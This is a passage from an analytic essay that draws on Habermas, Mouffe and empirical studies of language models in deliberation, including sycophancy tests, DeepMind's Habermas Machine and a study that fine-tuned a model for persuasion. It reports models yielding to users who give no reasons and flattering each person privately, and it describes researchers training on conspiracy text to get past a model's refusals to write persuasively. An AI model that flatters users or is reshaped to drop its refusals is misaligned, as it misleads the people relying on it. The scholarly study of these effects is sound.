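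Both models did best when the user's claim could be checked against facts, and worst on personal and professional questions about values. In Habermas's terms, they defended claims to truth better than claims to rightness. This fits Paolo Monti's view that chatbots have no stake in the relationships on which claims to rightness depend. A simpler explanation may be that raters can look up facts, but may reward the answer they like when there is nothing to look up. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite research by Mrinank Sharma and others, who found that human raters sometimes prefer well-written agreement to a correct objection, and that models trained on such ratings learn the same preference. If this explanation is right, much of the sycophancy comes from people's ratings in post-training rather than from the text people wrote.

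Sycophancy resembles the false consensus that Mouffe warns about, in that both hide a conflict without resolving it. But her consensus is shared and shuts some people out, while a sycophantic model agrees with each person privately. Suppose two sisters disagree about whether to move their father into a home, and each asks a chatbot and insists a little. One hears that moving him is the loving choice, and the other that keeping him at home is. Neither view has been excluded, but each sister goes into the argument surer of herself and knowing no more about why the other disagrees. Mouffe wants people to engage with their adversaries, and the chatbot has only repeated each sister's own opinion back to her.

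The study also depends on a distinction closer to Habermas than to Mouffe, because the judges had to tell reasons from pressure to separate a principled revision from a capitulation. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that people from different traditions might draw this line in different places, and suggest reporting scores under several standards. That addresses part of Mouffe's concern about who decides, but each standard still has to distinguish reasons from pressure.

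### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that DeepMind named after Habermas and intended to help people who disagree. Each member of a group of about five privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second predicts how each member would rank them, and the system uses these predicted rankings to hold a simulated election. The members then privately rank the top statements and write criticisms of the winner, and the system uses these criticisms to draft new statements.

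In 75 groups, members preferred the system's statements 56 percent of the time over those of a fellow participant who had some training as a mediator and could earn a bonus for writing a popular statement. Other groups became less divided over the session, as the gap between the shares of members for and against a proposal grew by about eight percentage points. Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions did not change, but those members couldn't answer one another, so this doesn't show that the system does better than an ordinary conversation.

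Tessler and colleagues also measured how much weight minority opinions had in the statements, using a program that rates how far a text agrees or disagrees with the proposal. The minority made up 29 percent of a group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 0.36. Yet when people's own opinions shifted, the majority grew more often than the minority, in 29 to 32 percent of the rounds compared with 20 to 26 percent.

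A follower of Mouffe might say that this is how a consensus absorbs its opponents, by including some of their words in the statement while they come round to the majority view. The figures are equally compatible with people having heard good arguments. Members gave their opinions privately and never met, so they had little reason to give way out of fear or politeness. However, "minority" here means only the people who were outnumbered on one question. A retired judge could be in the minority on the voting age, so the result is weak evidence about groups that usually go unheard. Young's objection to the chairman also applies to the system, since a follow-up article, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges that it may predict people's preferences less well if they struggle to express their views or don't write in standard English.

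Other critics think the system has little to do with Habermas. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the philosopher Alessandro Volpe objects that Habermas never wanted deliberation organized around consensus. In the abstract of *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement such a system produces. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that participants only supply and rate opinions, alone and in private. He also notes that a language model drafted the questions and the designers removed those likely to provoke extreme or offensive replies. He and Alvaro Oleart argue elsewhere that treating democracy's problems as technical ones harms deliberation.

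The complaint about privacy is the most serious. In the discussions Habermas described, a member who disliked a proposal could ask another why she supported it, and the answer might change either one's mind. This system instead searches for wording that people will accept, much as the salesman learns to predict his customers. But participants knew that an algorithm wrote the statements, and they could criticize what it wrote. Tessler and colleagues add that people may endorse a statement because it fairly records a disagreement. The system is therefore a useful drafting tool for a group that also meets, which is roughly what they recommend when they say that it should be part of a larger process.

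Ordinary models do worse than DeepMind's system at representing minorities. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 of them on 3,000 opinions about ten public questions and found that their summaries systematically under-represented minority views. The scores came mostly from a program trained on 3,600 human assessments of such summaries, and the program's scores agreed only moderately with people's. But the contrast is plausible, because DeepMind's system counts predicted votes and asks for criticisms, whereas a model that simply summarizes comments will tend to repeat what most of them say.

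An accurate summary can still fail if nobody takes it seriously. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 96 people in South Korea, in groups of three seniors and one junior who disagreed with them. In some groups, an AI system posted its own objections to the emerging consensus. In others, the junior could privately send the system a message, which it reworded and posted without naming her. The seniors discounted these messages because they seemed to come from a machine, and the juniors felt ignored. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), which covers the same two designs, adds that juniors were more satisfied when the system raised its own objections. Some seniors noticed that its messages drifted towards the group's emerging consensus.

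Hornsby and Langton's work helps explain the juniors' frustration. The seniors understood the words but did not recognize them as a colleague's dissent. Hiding the junior's name protected her from retaliation, but it also left the seniors with no one they owed an answer.

### Separating the text from the later training

Testing what a model learns from human text would require changing the text and keeping everything else the same. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) did part of this in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. They took a small version of Llama 3.1 that had already had post-training and trained it further in three stages. First, they trained it to predict text from conspiracy websites, a stage they needed because the original model kept refusing to write persuasively. Then they trained it to predict persuasive arguments. Finally, they trained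 it on pairs of arguments for the same claim to favour the one that had changed readers' minds more.

They assigned 835 Americans to read texts on ten political questions, either from one of these versions, from GPT-4 or from a neutral source. The version trained on persuasive arguments changed opinions by 0.30 of a standard deviation more than the one trained only on conspiracy text. The last stage added almost nothing (0.03). GPT-4 did no better than the neutral text, so a model that can persuade people in a conversation may fail to do so with a single page.

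The first two stages used the same kind of calculation as pretraining, so the choice of text can affect how persuasive a model is even when the model isn't rewarded for persuading. This gives some support to the objection from power, and is a reason not to blame everything on rewards. The support is limited because persuasive arguments may be honest, and because a model that has already had post-training may respond to new text differently from one that hasn't. The last stage might also have had a larger effect with more data.

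These experiments support the weak form of the hope, that human text supplies material developers have to build on. DeepMind started with Chinchilla, a model that had only been pretrained, and trained it on people's ratings of group statements. The resulting system did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that was only given instructions for the task. Tessler and colleagues attributed most of the statements' approval to the simulated election. Chinchilla had presumably learned from its text how people state and combine opinions, but it took further training and a voting rule to make this useful to people who disagree.

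The experiments give little support to the strong claim that learning language well already instills a tendency to seek agreement through reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o had both learned a great deal of language, yet they usually gave way to users who offered no reasons. A defender could answer that pretraining gave them this tendency and post-training spoiled it, which the experiments neither rule out nor suggest. The experiments also give little support to the objection from power, if it means that models take over a settled strategy from human text, because the same model can become more persuasive, more compliant or more even-handed depending on what developers do next.

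A more decisive experiment would start before post-training. A developer could pretrain one model mostly on advertisements and sales letters, and another mostly on discussions in which people correct each other and admit mistakes. Both would then advise people on the two savings accounts, with instructions that mention the commission and, halfway through, the hidden fee. If the strong hope is right, even the model trained on advertisements should tend to stop recommending the bad account. If models inherit the orientation of their text, only the model trained on discussions should. The developer could then give both models the same post-training and repeat the test to see how much of the difference remained.
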